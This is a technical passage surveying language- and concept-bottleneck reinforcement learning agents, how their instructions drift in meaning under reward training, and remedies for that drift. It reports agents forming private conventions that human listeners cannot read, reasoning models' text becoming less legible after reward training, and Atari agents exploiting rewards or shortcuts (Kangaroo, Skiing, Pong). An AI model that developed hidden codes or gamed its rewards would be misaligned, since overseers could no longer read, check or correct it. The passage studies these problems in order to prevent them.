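The experiment also shows that the instructor can be limited to a fixed list even when the executor isn't. The released code lets a person take over as instructor, and with the recurrent executor, though not the one-hot one, that person can type sentences that aren't on the list. A builder can therefore restrict the agent's own instructions without restricting a person's.

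### Letting a language model propose the list

*Rule-Bottleneck Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a short list of rules but replaces the list at every step. The method is for allocating limited resources in areas such as healthcare and public policy. A language model proposes five rules for the current situation, and a small policy trained with reinforcement learning picks one. The language model then chooses the action based on that rule and a description of the situation.

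This makes learning from reward manageable, since the trained selector has only five options to compare. It also covers situations nobody anticipated, if the language model proposes something useful. If all five rules are bad, the selector has to pick a bad one. The rules are harder to audit than a permanent list because they don't exist until the agent needs them. The builder should log all five, since the selected rule alone doesn't show whether a better one was available.

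The language model receives both the selected rule and a description of the situation when it chooses an action, so it could reach the same decision without the rule. The training reward also includes the language model's own rating of how well the rule explains the decision, which favours rules that sound like plausible explanations. A survey of 40 people about the explanations also measures only plausibility, because the respondents could not see whether the rule had determined the action.

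### Selecting a sentence but passing on a vector

Some tasks come with instructions. *Select-to-Act* (Zhang, Koziak and Guo, 2026) uses a game called RTFM, in which an agent on a 10-by-10 grid has to deal with monsters using items it can collect. Each episode comes with a document that explains how to win, and the details change between episodes. The instructor uses the document's sentences, up to 64, as its list and selects one every ten steps. Unlike HAL, the method trains both levels on reward at the same time.

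With one monster and simply worded goals, the agent won 99% of its games. This matched Reader, an earlier method that learns a model of the game and plans ahead with it. With two monsters, naturally worded goals and shuffled sentences, the agent won 29%, compared with 24% for Reader and 83% for a planner with access to the true simulator.

The log contains the selected sentence, but the executor receives it only as a vector. A frozen language model turns the sentence into 384 numbers, and a small trainable network converts those into the 256 that the executor receives, along with a summary of the game and the goal. If two sentences differ only in the name of a monster, their vectors may be so similar that the executor treats them as the same instruction.

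The small network's training makes this more of a concern, because it uses only the instructor's objective. It therefore favours information that helps the instructor choose a sentence, and nothing in it directly preserves the details the executor needs to carry that sentence out. The instructor also receives a bonus when the sentence's vector resembles the average vector of the states that follow. This bonus measures only the similarity between two learned vectors, whereas HAL's checking program tests whether an instruction has come true.

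Zhang and colleagues report win rates but do not measure how much of the sentence's information the executor uses. One result gives some reason to doubt that it uses much. During evaluation, the instructor normally picks the sentence with the highest score. When it instead picked at random in proportion to the scores, the win rate in the game with two monsters and naturally worded goals only fell from 30% to 29%. Perhaps one sentence nearly always had most of the probability, so the random choice was usually the same, or the executor may have made little use of the sentence. A builder could test this by giving the executor an unrelated sentence from the document, then one with a single important word changed, and checking whether its actions change.

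### Using written rules only to guide training

Some skills are hard to put into words at all. Srivastava, Colas and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Learning with a Language Bottleneck*, let a language model write freely but do not rely on it for the whole policy. Their method repeats three steps:

1. The agent acts in the environment and records its episodes.
2. A language model compares the episodes with the highest and lowest rewards and writes a rule that might explain the difference.
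3. The agent updates its policy with the rule as a guide.

In one experiment, the agent has to get through a maze of 7 by 7 cells. Some of the cells are coloured, with red meaning that the best move is south and blue meaning north and then east. The agent keeps a table $Q$ of the future reward it expects from each move in each cell. The language model reads the current rule and gives a probability to each move, written $\pi_{\mathcal{L}}$. When the agent updates its table, it assumes that its next move will be

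$$a_{t+1} = \arg\max_a \left[\, Q(s_{t+1}, a) + \lambda \log \pi_{\mathcal{L}}(a \mid s_{t+1}) \right]$$

and moves the value of its current action towards $r_{t+1} + \gamma\, Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})$. The weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly the rule influences the update. (The published formula has $s_t$ in the last term, which appears to be a slip.)

The rule helped the agent learn a new maze with the same colour code faster than agents without rules, but it did not speed up learning in the first maze. Rules based on randomized rewards slowed learning in the first maze, so the content of the rule mattered. Rules also helped people in a study with 50 students, where those who received a rule solved a new maze in fewer steps than those who received either a picture of the best moves in the old maze or no help.

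However, the rules describe the finished policy poorly. Once the table is complete, the agent takes the move with the highest value and no longer uses the rule. The rules also leave out much of what the agent has learned. The final rule mentioned red cells in every run but explained blue cells in only 60% of runs. When the researchers let the language model navigate with the final rules and no table, it never reached the goal within the time limit.

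In other experiments by Srivastava and colleagues, a language model is itself the policy and receives the rule in its prompt, so the rule is again an input to the choice of action. The rule can still be too vague to be useful. In a task of describing photographs of birds, one rule was to convey "the serenity of a snowy day". The researchers also warn that people may trust a generated rule too much when safety is at stake.

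### A procedure for choosing

None of these experiments compares a fixed list of instructions with freely written ones in the same agent, so the following steps rely partly on reasoning about how the designs work.

1. Collect instructions that people would give in the task and set some of them aside. Build a list from the rest, merging paraphrases, and ask people whether it contains an acceptable match for each instruction you set aside. If it nearly always does, use the closed list. A one-hot encoding may be enough if the list is short and every entry has plenty of training examples.
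2. If the missing instructions differ only in a number, a colour or a place, keep the list closed and add slots, as in "build [number] archers". Use an executor that reads the words, so that practice with one version helps with the others.
3. If the list needs hundreds of entries, use an instructor that reads the words too. Keep adding sentences until performance stops improving, which had not happened at 500 sentences in MiniRTS.
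4. If each task comes with its own written guidance, let the instructor select from that text. If the executor receives a vector, test whether it responds to small but important changes in the sentence.
5. If nobody can write the list in advance, let a language model propose a few candidates and train a policy to choose between them.
6. Let the instructor write freely if there are many human examples to imitate and the executor has learned from equally varied language.
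7. If words can describe only part of the skill, use generated rules to guide training, and don't present them as reasons for individual actions.

If a wrong action could injure someone, the first three options are worth some loss of performance, because only they let a tester try every instruction before the agent is in use.

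## Keeping instructions true to their meaning during reward training

A frozen executor keeps its vocabulary but stops improving. A builder who wants stronger play may therefore train the instructor and executor together on reward, and then nothing holds the words in place. For a single decision, the expected reward of a latent-language policy without a bypass is

$$J = \sum_{o,m,a} p(o)\, I(m \mid o)\, E(a \mid m)\, R(o, a)$$

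where $p(o)$ is the probability of each observation. The reward $R(o,a)$ depends on the observation and the action, but not on the message $m$. Suppose the instructor starts writing "open the door" wherever it used to write "fetch the key", and the other way round, and the executor swaps its responses to match. Every observation still leads to the same action, so $J$ stays the same. A list of 500 sentences allows 500! such reshufflings, a number with over 1,100 digits, and they all earn the same reward.

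Semantic drift can therefore occur while the agent's reward keeps rising. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) trained a French-to-English translator and an English-to-German translator together, and rewarded the first according to the probability the second assigned to the correct German. In one pair, the first translator came to use "punk" for "child", but the German sentences were still about a child. "Punk" appeared 15 times in the 35 captions where a human translator had written "child", although no training text linked the two words.

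The same experiment also produced syntactic drift, a loss of grammar. One message about an old man in a black jacket began "a old teaching black watching on the table table table". A closed plan space prevents syntactic drift, but the executor can still give the listed sentences new meanings.

### A game with two messages

Jacob and colleagues work out when drift happens in the smallest possible case. The instructor sees a triangle or a square with equal probability and sends either "push red" or "push blue". The executor sees only the message and pushes one of two buttons. The reward is 1 for pushing red after a triangle or blue after a square, and 0 otherwise.

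Each agent has a single parameter. The instructor names the correct button with probability $\theta_I$, and the executor pushes the button named in the message with probability $\theta_E$. The pair succeeds if both follow English or if both reverse it:

$$J = \theta_I \theta_E + (1-\theta_I)(1-\theta_E)$$

Training moves each parameter in the direction that raises $J$:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_I} = 2\left(\theta_E - \tfrac12\right), \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_E} = 2\left(\theta_I - \tfrac12\right)$$

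(The paper prints half these values, which changes the speed of learning but not where it ends.) Each agent moves towards English only while the other is right more than half the time. If training takes very small steps, adding the two equations gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(\theta_I + \theta_E - 1\right) = 2\left(\theta_I + \theta_E - 1\right)$$

The quantity in brackets grows exponentially and never changes sign, while the difference between the two parameters shrinks. If the starting parameters add up to more than 1, both end at 1 and the pair uses English. If they add up to less than 1, both end at 0, so the instructor always names the wrong button, the executor always pushes the one that wasn't named, and the pair still earns the full reward.

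Suppose an instructor starts at 0.3 and an executor at 0.6. The executor is right more often than not, but the sum is only 0.9. At first the instructor moves towards English, while the executor moves away from it twice as fast. When the executor has fallen to 0.5, the instructor has only reached about 0.33, and then both fall to 0. The training curve looks like a success even though both end at 0, because the expected reward climbs from 0.46 to 1.

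If the instructor starts at 0.45 instead, the sum is 1.05. The executor still falls at first, to about 0.59, but the instructor passes 0.5 in time and both rise to 1.

In this game, a good start by one agent makes up for a poor start by the other. An executor that starts at 0.95 will drift only if the instructor starts below 0.05. This is a reason to train both levels on human examples before using reward. Real agents use hundreds of sentences, though, and some could drift while others keep their meaning.

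### Sharing one executor between two tasks

Jacob and colleagues' remedy is to add a second task with the opposite rewards, so that a triangle now calls for blue. A second instructor learns this task, and both instructors use the same executor. Let $\theta_{I1}$ and $\theta_{I2}$ be the probabilities that each instructor sends "push red" for a triangle and "push blue" for a square. English now requires $\theta_{I1}$ to be 1 and $\theta_{I2}$ to be 0. The gradients of the average reward are

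$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_{I1}} = \theta_E - \tfrac12, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_{I2}} = \tfrac12 - \theta_E, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_E} = \theta_{I1} - \theta_{I2}$$

If both instructors start at 0.3, the executor's gradient is zero at first, because the pull away from English in one task cancels the pull toward it in the other. With the executor at 0.6, the first instructor moves up and the second moves down. The gap between them then pushes the executor up until it reaches 1, so the agents end up using English, whereas the same starting point led to drift with one task.

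The reversed code would still earn full reward in both tasks. The second task only prevents training from reaching it, and the proof needs conditions that a real agent may not meet:

- The executor has to start above 0.5.
- Both instructors have to start at the same value. If they started at 0.3 and 0.5, these equations would take an executor at 0.6 down to 0.
- The tasks have to be opposites. A second copy of the first task would offer no protection.
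- The executor must not know which task it is in, or it could keep a separate code for each.
- Each agent has one parameter, so the executor cannot change what one message means and leave the other alone.

Jacob and colleagues point out that their proof covers only the simplest policies, and they leave richer agents and larger message sets to future work.

### Multitask training in MiniRTS

They also tested the idea in the strategy game MiniRTS, starting with an instructor and executor that had learned by imitation. In reward training, a win earned 1 and a loss or draw earned −1. They created extra tasks by changing how effective each kind of unit is against the others. Each version of the game had its own instructor, which started as a copy of the imitation-trained one, and all the versions shared one executor.

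The table gives win rates under the original rules. For the last column, the researchers replaced the instructor with one trained only to imitate humans, so it could not have learned a private code with the executor.

| Reward training | With its own instructor | With the imitation-only instructor |
|---|---|---|
| Original game, 15,000 games | 65.7% | 48.4% |
| Original and two variants, 15,000 games each | 76.5% | 60.7% |
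| Original game, 45,000 games | 86.9% | 59.2% |
| Original and two variants, 45,000 games each | 90.6% | 67.2% |

Before reward training, the imitation-trained instructor and executor won 30.3% of their games. Both kinds of executor won more than that even with the replacement instructor, so they must have kept much of the language's ordinary meaning.

Jacob and colleagues treat the last column as a measure of drift, and it favours multitask training. However, the replacement instructor also chooses weaker strategies, because it never learned from winning or losing, so any executor would win less often with it, even one that interpreted every instruction correctly. The multitask executor may also be better at fighting. After 15,000 games per version, it leads by 10.8 percentage points when each executor has its own instructor and by 12.3 with the replacement, so most of its lead does not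 come from the change of instructor.

The amount of practice also matters. The multitask executor in the second row played 45,000 games. An executor that played the same number entirely under the original rules won 59.2% with the replacement instructor, only 1.5 points less than the multitask executor. On three other versions of the game, with instructors trained for those versions, the multitask executor led by 2.4 to 4.2 points.

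The instructions affected play. On one of those versions, the multitask executor won 88.3% of games with a suitable instructor, but 33.2% with one that chose instructions at random.

A more direct test is to check what the executor builds. Jacob and colleagues gave each executor randomly chosen instructions, kept the cases in which the instruction named a unit to build and the executor built some unit, and tabulated the units named against the units built. If an executor made no mistakes, all the probability would lie on the table's diagonal. The off-diagonal entries added up to 2.98 for the executor trained on one game and 1.98 for the multitask one. If the table covers all seven kinds of unit, the executors built the wrong unit about 43% and 28% of the time. This is better evidence than the win rates, because a skilled executor gets no credit for building the wrong unit. But the researchers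 report these sums only for executors trained on reward, so some of the errors may have come from the earlier imitation training.

The meaning of "swordman" shifted more than that of other words. Spearmen are slightly stronger overall, so an executor that builds spearmen when told to build swordmen tends to win more, and reward reinforces the mistake. An easy precaution would be to look for pairs of instructions where one usually leads to more reward than the other, and check those words first.

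Multitask training requires several tasks that use the same vocabulary for different purposes, and an instructor for each. It can also lower performance. On one variant, the multitask agent won 79.4% of the time, compared with 82.2% for an agent trained on that variant alone. With three times the training, the gap grew to nearly 8 percentage points.

### Freezing one side or mixing in imitation

Most measurements of other remedies come from pairs of machine translators, in which one translates French to English and the other translates that English to German. The first corresponds to the instructor and the second to the executor. Researchers use these pairs because they can compare the intermediate English with a human translation. The scores below, from Lee and colleagues, are BLEU scores, which measure how closely the wording matches a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

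| Training | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| French-to-English translator frozen | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Reward only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Reward and fluency | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Reward, fluency and pictures | 23.65 | 27.87 |

Freezing the first translator preserved its English perfectly, but the German score was about two points lower than with training on reward alone. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) reports a larger gap in a similar experiment. German improved by 5.3 points with the first translator frozen and by 11.3 points with both translators trained, but training both lowered the English score by 10.2 points.

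A builder can also train one level at a time. *PilotRL* (2025), a method for language model agents, first improves planning and plan-following separately, then optimises them jointly. *Memory Intelligence Agent* (2026) trains the executor on reward while the planner is frozen, then trains the planner. Training in turns gives the meaning of instructions some protection during each stage, but the executor can still learn a new response to a familiar sentence if that response brings more reward, and the planner can then adapt to it.

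Mixing in imitation means adding a loss for departing from human examples, with a weight $\alpha$:

$$L = L_{\text{reward}} + \alpha L_{\text{imitation}}$$

With the weight $\alpha$ set to 0.1, Lu and colleagues' translators gained 11.8 points in German, but their English deteriorated. Weights of 1 and 5 stopped this drift but left the German scores 0.9 and 3.6 points, respectively, below those of seeded iterated learning, the best method in the experiment.

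Seeded iterated learning trains a temporary copy of the agents on reward, collects the English it produces, and has the original translator imitate that English for a limited number of steps. The cycle then repeats. Short imitation tends to pass on regular patterns and lose oddities. The method raised the German score by 12.6 points without lowering the English score. When the researchers stopped the cycle and continued with ordinary reward training, the English score fell sharply, so a builder would have to keep repeating the cycle throughout training.

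Mixing in imitation may also fail over long training. In a follow-up, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) found that the English collapsed suddenly after about 150,000 steps. A larger weight on imitation delayed the collapse but lowered the German score. The collapse came just as the reward and imitation losses began pulling the translator's parameters in opposite directions. The researchers suspect a mismatch in the data, because the imitation examples came from a general translation dataset and the reward task used image captions. Combining imitation with the seeded cycle avoided the collapse. Human instructions recorded in the task itself, like those for MiniRTS, should cause less conflict, though these experiments didn't test that.

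### Rewarding fluency and a match with the picture

A language-model penalty lowers the reward for improbable sentences. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, it restored much of the quality of the English translations and also improved the German ones, probably by keeping the first translator to sentences that the second could use. But the language model scored the English without reference to the French, so the penalty would not lower the reward for a fluent mistranslation. The penalty also does little for an instructor that chooses from a fixed list of sentences, because those are already fluent.

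Visual grounding adds a check on meaning. Each French sentence in the experiment described a photograph, and a separate model scored how well the English matched that photograph. With both the fluency and picture rewards, the researchers no longer saw cases like "punk". The picture reward alone did little to improve the wording, and the English score was only 14.20. The choice of training text for the language model mattered about as much as adding pictures. Training it on captions raised the English score to 25.05 without the picture reward and 26.24 with it.

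This approach requires captioned images and a model that can compare them with sentences. Instructions are also harder to ground than captions, because "build three archers" describes something that hasn't happened yet. A designer would therefore need to check the situation after the executor has acted, as HAL's checking program does. The agents could also learn to exploit the checking model's mistakes.

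### Comparing the trained partner with human listeners

Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, used a game in which a speaker describes one of two cartoon scenes and a listener must pick it out. They measured syntactic drift by the probability of a message under a language model, and semantic drift by its probability under a captioning model that sees the target scene. They also tested for pragmatic drift, in which the speaker and listener develop a convention that people can't read in the words. This has probably happened if the listener trained with the speaker does better than human listeners.

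| Speaker | Trained listener | Human listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Captioning model, no reward | 77% | 78% |
| Reward only, no human language | 98% | 50% |
| Captioning model, then reward | 82% | 62% |
| The same, with a penalty for leaving the captioning model's distribution | 79% | 69% |
| Reward mixed with captioning at equal weight | 90% | 69% |
| Frozen captioning model, with reward choosing among its sentences | 83% | 86% |

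Whenever reward could change the captioning model's weights, people did worse than they did with the original model. The penalty and the added imitation reduced this drop but did not eliminate it. The best speaker in the table kept the captioning model fixed, drew 20 sentences from it and learned which one to send. Its listeners can read its messages, but it cannot send a useful sentence unless the captioning model generates it.

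Freezing the listener, which corresponds to the executor, did not fully prevent the speaker's words from losing their meaning. A speaker trained with the penalty and a frozen listener succeeded 81% of the time with that listener and 75% with people. Another, trained on reward mixed with a little captioning, succeeded 80% of the time with the listener and 68% with people. These speakers had apparently learned what worked on one particular listener.

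The researchers then had a speaker choose among captions that people had written for the target scene, so every message was true and in good English. When reward trained only the choice of caption, the trained listener picked the right scene 88% of the time and people 92%. When reward also changed both agents' image-processing networks, the trained listener rose to 96% and people fell to 88%. In one case the speaker sent "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes, and the trained listener still picked the right one. The sentence had acquired an extra meaning, much as a concept value can carry information beyond its label. Checking the grammar and truth of every message would not have revealed this.

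### Drift in reasoning models

The newest evidence comes from language models that write out their reasoning before answering. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove that imitating written examples limits how far the reasoning can move from human language, but training on the correctness of the final answer does not. This is the missing-$m$ problem again, since the reward doesn't depend on the reasoning text.

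Sullivan and Koller tested three small models on school mathematics problems, with five runs for each model and training method. To measure legibility, they showed other language models parts of the reasoning without the question and asked them to guess the answer it led to. For Llama and Gemma, the reasoning was less legible after reward training than after imitation, even between versions with similar accuracy. For Qwen, there was almost no difference. Qwen could already solve many of the problems and mostly had to learn to stop after answering, so they argue that drift arises when a model has to discover new behaviour, though three models are too few to establish this.

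Llama and Gemma models from different reward runs were also worse at following each other's reasoning than models from different imitation runs. If instructors and executors behave the same way, a glossary of drifted terms from one training run would help little with the next. The comparison is indirect, however, because a reasoning model uses the text it writes and has no separate executor.

Sullivan and Koller also prove that any limit on drift limits the best achievable reward, and conclude that keeping reasoning legible may require giving up some performance. But their definition of drift includes the final answers. People sometimes give wrong answers, so a model that always answers correctly counts as having drifted even if its reasoning reads like a person's. The theorem therefore doesn't show that better performance requires less readable reasoning, and they haven't yet tested it experimentally.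 In the translation experiments, the effect on performance depended on the method used to prevent drift. Freezing the first translator or weighting imitation heavily limited the quality of the German, while the fluency reward and seeded iterated learning produced better English and better German than training on reward alone.

Another recent approach repeatedly tests individual words. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) tests agents on shared events and certifies the terms they apply in nearly the same way. The agents then reason only with certified terms, and repeated tests can detect later drift. This reduced disagreement by 51% in fine-tuned language models. But the tests would miss a change that all the agents share, such as using "punk" for "child". To guard against this, a builder can keep a copy of the executor from before reward training, give both versions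 the same instructions in the same situations, and ask a person to review the cases where their actions differ.

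## Building a policy that must act through named concepts

Instructions can lose their meaning because the reward doesn't depend on the words. A concept-bottleneck policy is partly protected from this because each of its concept values has a right answer at every time step, such as whether a door is open. A designer who has the right answers can penalise errors throughout training, which helps keep "door open" close to its ordinary meaning as the agent improves.

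### The three parts

The agents that Grupen trained to play cooking and capture-the-flag games in small grid worlds have a typical layout:

1. The concept predictor, $g$, receives an image of the 5-by-5 squares around the agent, along with the agent's position and orientation. Several layers combine these inputs, and a final linear layer compresses them into concept values.
2. The concept layer holds those values. A scalar or binary concept needs one number, and a categorical concept needs one for each option.
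3. The action predictor, $f$, is a small network that receives the concept layer and nothing else. It outputs a probability for each action.

An agent that needs memory can keep it before the concept layer, or store past concept values after it. If a memory after the layer stored anything else, information could reach the action predictor without passing through the concepts. The value estimate can use any information, because it plays no part in choosing actions after training.

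### A loss for each type of concept

Training adds a penalty for wrong concept values to the ordinary reinforcement learning loss:

$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + \lambda \sum_j L_j(c_j, \hat c_j)$$

Here $c_j$ is the correct value of concept $j$, $\hat c_j$ is the predicted value, and $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts matter. The form of $L_j$ depends on the concept:

- For a scalar, such as a distance, it is the squared error.
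- For a binary concept, the network outputs a probability, and the loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability given to the right answer.
- For a categorical concept, a softmax converts the numbers for the options into probabilities that add up to 1. The loss is again $-\ln p$ for the right option.

Each categorical concept needs its own softmax, because in a shared one, raising the probability of one concept's option would lower the probabilities of other concepts' options. *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) also replaces the log loss with a focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the network already gets right and so helps when some options are rare.

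Grupen keeps concept accuracy out of the reward. If the agent were rewarded for accurate predictions, it could increase its reward by avoiding situations whose concepts were hard to predict.

He also tested nine values of $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 10. Up to 0.5, the agents matched ordinary PPO. Above 0.75, their reward fell, and at 5 or more it dropped to zero in every environment except the simplest kitchen, because the concept loss overwhelmed the reward signal.

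### One step with numbers

Suppose the key-and-door agent is carrying the key and facing the locked door from the next square. Its concept predictor outputs these values:

| Concept | Correct value | Predicted value | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying the key | yes | 0.9 | 0.105 |
| Door open | no | 0.1 | 0.105 |
| Object in front | door | door 0.8, key 0.1, nothing 0.1 | 0.223 |
| Distance to door, in squares | 1 | 1.2 | 0.040 |

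The losses add up to about 0.47. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, they contribute about 0.047 to the total loss. If the designer had measured distance in pixels, at 32 pixels to a square, the distance loss alone would be about 41, far larger than the others. Scalars therefore need rescaling to a similar range before training.

The action predictor is usually a small network, but a few weighted sums are enough to show how it works. Let $k$ be the value for carrying the key, $u$ for the door being open, $d$ for a door in front and $x$ for the distance. Suppose training has produced these scores:

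$$\begin{aligned}
\text{operate} &= 2k + 3d - 4u = 3.8 \\
\text{move forward} &= 4u + 0.5x = 1.0 \\
\text{turn} &= 0.5
\end{aligned}$$

A softmax over the scores gives a 91% chance of operating the door, 6% of moving forward and 3% of turning. If someone overwrites "door open" with 1, the scores become 0.2, 4.6 and 0.5, and the chance of moving forward rises to 97%.

### How this differs from classifying images

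Koh and colleagues' classifiers learned from a fixed set of images, but a reinforcement learning agent produces its own training data, which change as it learns. An untrained agent wanders near the start and may never see an open door, so a concept predictor trained only on those early states can fail once the agent gets further. Ye and colleagues tested this on an image-based task of balancing a pole on a cart. Their agent reached the maximum reward when they collected concept labels over several rounds, but only 53% of it when they collected all the labels in one round.

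Successive states are also nearly identical, so labelling them all wastes much of the effort. When Ye and colleagues stopped spacing out the states they labelled, their agent's reward on DoorKey fell from 99% to 78% of the maximum.

Errors also accumulate over an episode. If the predictor misreads a concept on 1% of steps and any misreading ruins the attempt, the agent gets through 100 steps only 37% of the time. Real errors are not independent, which can make things worse. An agent that misreads a closed door as open will walk into it, stay where it is, receive the same image and probably misread it again.

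Zabounidis and colleagues moved policies from simulation to real robots. In a two-against-two game of tag, one policy won 83% of simulated games but only 25% of games with the robots. When a program supplied the correct concept values, it won 95%. Each policy played only 20 real games, but a gap that large suggests that the concept predictor caused most of the drop.

### Joint, sequential or alternating training

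In joint training, both parts learn at once from the combined loss. The concept predictor always trains on the states the current policy visits, and the reward can make the concept values more useful for choosing actions. However, the reward can also push those values away from their labels or lead the network to put extra information in them. Joint training also requires labels for every state, which is practical if a simulator supplies them.

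In sequential training, the concept predictor learns only from concept labels, and the action predictor then learns from the concept predictor's output. Koh and colleagues also tried training the action predictor on correct concept labels instead. In an agent, that would leave the action predictor unprepared for the concept predictor's mistakes.

Grupen approximated sequential training by blocking the reward's gradient at the concept layer, so the reward changed only the action predictor. In the simplest kitchen, this method earned about as much reward as joint training. It also avoids the problem of outdated states, because the concept predictor can keep learning from fresh labels. It seems a sensible starting point when labels are easy to obtain and their meaning matters, although one kitchen is weak evidence.

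Alternating training suits tasks where people have to provide the labels. Ye and colleagues train the concept predictor on a small labelled set, then freeze it while the action predictor learns from reward. They then use the improved policy to collect new states for labelling.

### Soft or hard values

A soft layer passes its probabilities to the action predictor, which can then take uncertainty into account. In the worked example, operating the door and moving forward become equally likely when "door open" is 0.45. A hard layer would round 0.45 to "closed" and 0.55 to "open", so a slight change in the image could switch the action.

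Hard values are easier to interpret because a rounded binary value can only mean yes or no. With soft values, the network could use the difference between 0.62 and 0.67 to encode information unrelated to the door. But rounding blocks the gradient, so training on reward can't improve the concept predictor through a hard layer without some approximation.

*Prism* is an extreme case of hard values because it reduces the whole position on a 7-by-7 Go board to one number. It trains an ordinary agent, freezes the part that encodes the board, and groups the resulting vectors into $K$ clusters. A new action predictor then receives only the number of the nearest cluster, so the policy can have at most $K$ different sets of action probabilities.

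Zabounidis and colleagues use "hard" and "soft" differently. Their hard policy has a strict bottleneck, and their soft policy adds an unlabelled channel.

### A strict layer or an extra channel

The extra channel is a short vector that carries whatever information the concepts leave out. It is a deliberate bypass for cases where the list of concepts is incomplete.

In Zabounidis and colleagues' game of tag, scripted attackers try to reach a goal while defenders learn to tag them. The full list has five concepts: whether an opponent is within tagging range, the attackers' strategy, which attacker to chase, and each opponent's relative orientation and distance. The researchers removed orientation and distance from the policy with the extra channel, and from some strict policies for comparison. The table gives the defenders' win rates in simulation.

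| Policy | 2 against 2 | 3 against 3 | 5 against 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, five concepts | 83% | 74% | 78% |
| Strict, three concepts | 23% | 27% | not reported |
| Three concepts and extra channel | 51% | 55% | 32% |
| No concepts | 19% | 16% | 31% |

In the two smaller games, the channel recovered roughly half of the performance lost when concepts were missing, but it was unreliable. The win rate in the two-against-two game had a standard deviation of 35 percentage points across only two training runs. In the largest game, the policy did no better than one without concepts.

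The strict policy outperformed the policy without concepts partly because it received extra help. For example, the label for which attacker to chase came from a rule that picks the nearest attacker and keeps it as the target until someone tags it. This label describes a decision, so the designers had already supplied part of the strategy.

To discourage the channel from duplicating the concepts, the researchers whiten the two together, which removes correlations between their values. They often had to whiten them only partially, because full whitening made training less stable. *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proposes another variant that directly discourages correlation between the channel and the concepts. Neither approach guarantees that the channel contains no concept information, because values can be related without being correlated.

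An extra channel is probably most useful for diagnosis. If adding one raises the reward a lot, the list of concepts is probably incomplete, and the builder can look for what is missing and then remove the channel.

### Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents

The action predictor doesn't have to be a neural network. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use a decision tree, along with two layers of concepts. Their Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents, or SCoBots, play Atari games in three steps:

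1. An object extractor lists the objects on the screen with their type, current and previous positions, size, colour and orientation.
2. Fixed functions calculate relations from these properties, such as the vertical distance between two objects or the speed of one.
3. The action predictor chooses a move from the relations and, if the designer allows it, the original properties.

The experiments skip the hardest part of a concept bottleneck, which is training the concept predictor. The objects come from OCAtari, a program that reads their positions from the game's memory, so the agent's concept values are almost always right. To test the effect of errors, the researchers hid objects 5% of the time and added position errors of about three pixels. Scores held up in every game except Kangaroo, but this test covered only agents that still had a neural network as the action predictor.

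The tree is built last, after PPO has trained a small neural network to choose actions from the relations. An algorithm called VIPER then copies the network into a tree. It lets the tree play, records what the network would have done in the states the tree reaches, and fits a new tree to those examples. This prepares the tree for situations that its own mistakes lead to.

Each branch of the tree compares a value with a threshold. In one state of the game Skiing, for example, the agent steered right because the horizontal distance to a flag was more than 15 pixels. The tree can compare the heights of two objects in one test if the difference between them is on its list of relations. With only the two heights, it needs a long series of tests to approximate the same comparison. Removing the relations lowered the trees' scores in six of the nine games but noticeably affected the neural versions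 only in Seaquest, since a network can learn to compute the relations.

A person can follow the path behind a single decision, but the whole policy is much harder to understand if the tree is large. Delfosse and colleagues mention shallower trees as a possible next step.

### Scores against deep agents

The researchers compared SCoBots with deep agents, which choose actions directly from the screen image. All trained on 20 million frames. For the guided SCoBots, a person removed concepts and actions that seemed unnecessary and, in some games, added rewards based on the concepts. The last column shows deep agents on an older version of the games. The newer version repeats the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, which makes play less predictable.

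| Game | Unguided SCoBot | Guided SCoBot | Deep agent | Deep agent, older version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 5,080 | 5,043 | 2,127 | 10,433 |
| Bowling | 106.6 | 137.4 | 102.2 | 51.4 |
| Boxing | 97.1 | 69.0 | 90.3 | 99.5 |
| Freeway | 32.8 | 32.9 | 33.6 | 33.6 |
| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 | 13,297 |
| Pong | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.4 | 20.9 |
| Seaquest | 1,055 | 2,411 | 837 | 1,262 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −6,530 | −23,004 | −22,983 |
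| Tennis | 2.4 | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 |

In Boxing, the guided version of SCoBots scored 21 points less than the deep agent, although Delfosse and colleagues describe SCoBots as at least on par with deep agents in every game. The unguided version scored 97.1, so the person pruning the list probably removed something useful.

The unguided SCoBots are the fairer comparison, since the deep agents received no guidance either. They matched or beat the deep agents in every game except Freeway, where they were slightly behind. But they received almost perfect object positions, while the deep agents had to find the objects in the image. The deep agents scored much higher on the older versions of Asterix and Kangaroo, which suggests that they were a weak baseline in those games, though the researchers give no SCoBot scores on the older versions.

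Some of the guided agents' gains come from the added rewards. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb up to her captive joey, but an agent can score more by punching monkeys at the bottom. With an added reward for moving towards the joey, the guided agents completed the level, while the other agents did not.

Such rewards are easy to write with named concepts but can still be hard to get right. In Skiing, the researchers first added a reward based on the distance to the next two flags. The agent learned to stop between the flags, so they had to add another reward for speed.

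### The shortcut in Pong

In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. Delfosse and colleagues inspected the tree of an unguided SCoBot and found that the agent largely ignored the ball and chose its moves based on the vertical distance between its own paddle and its opponent's.

This worked because the game's programmed opponent follows the ball with a short delay. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle was 0.996. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the paddle may have been the more reliable guide.

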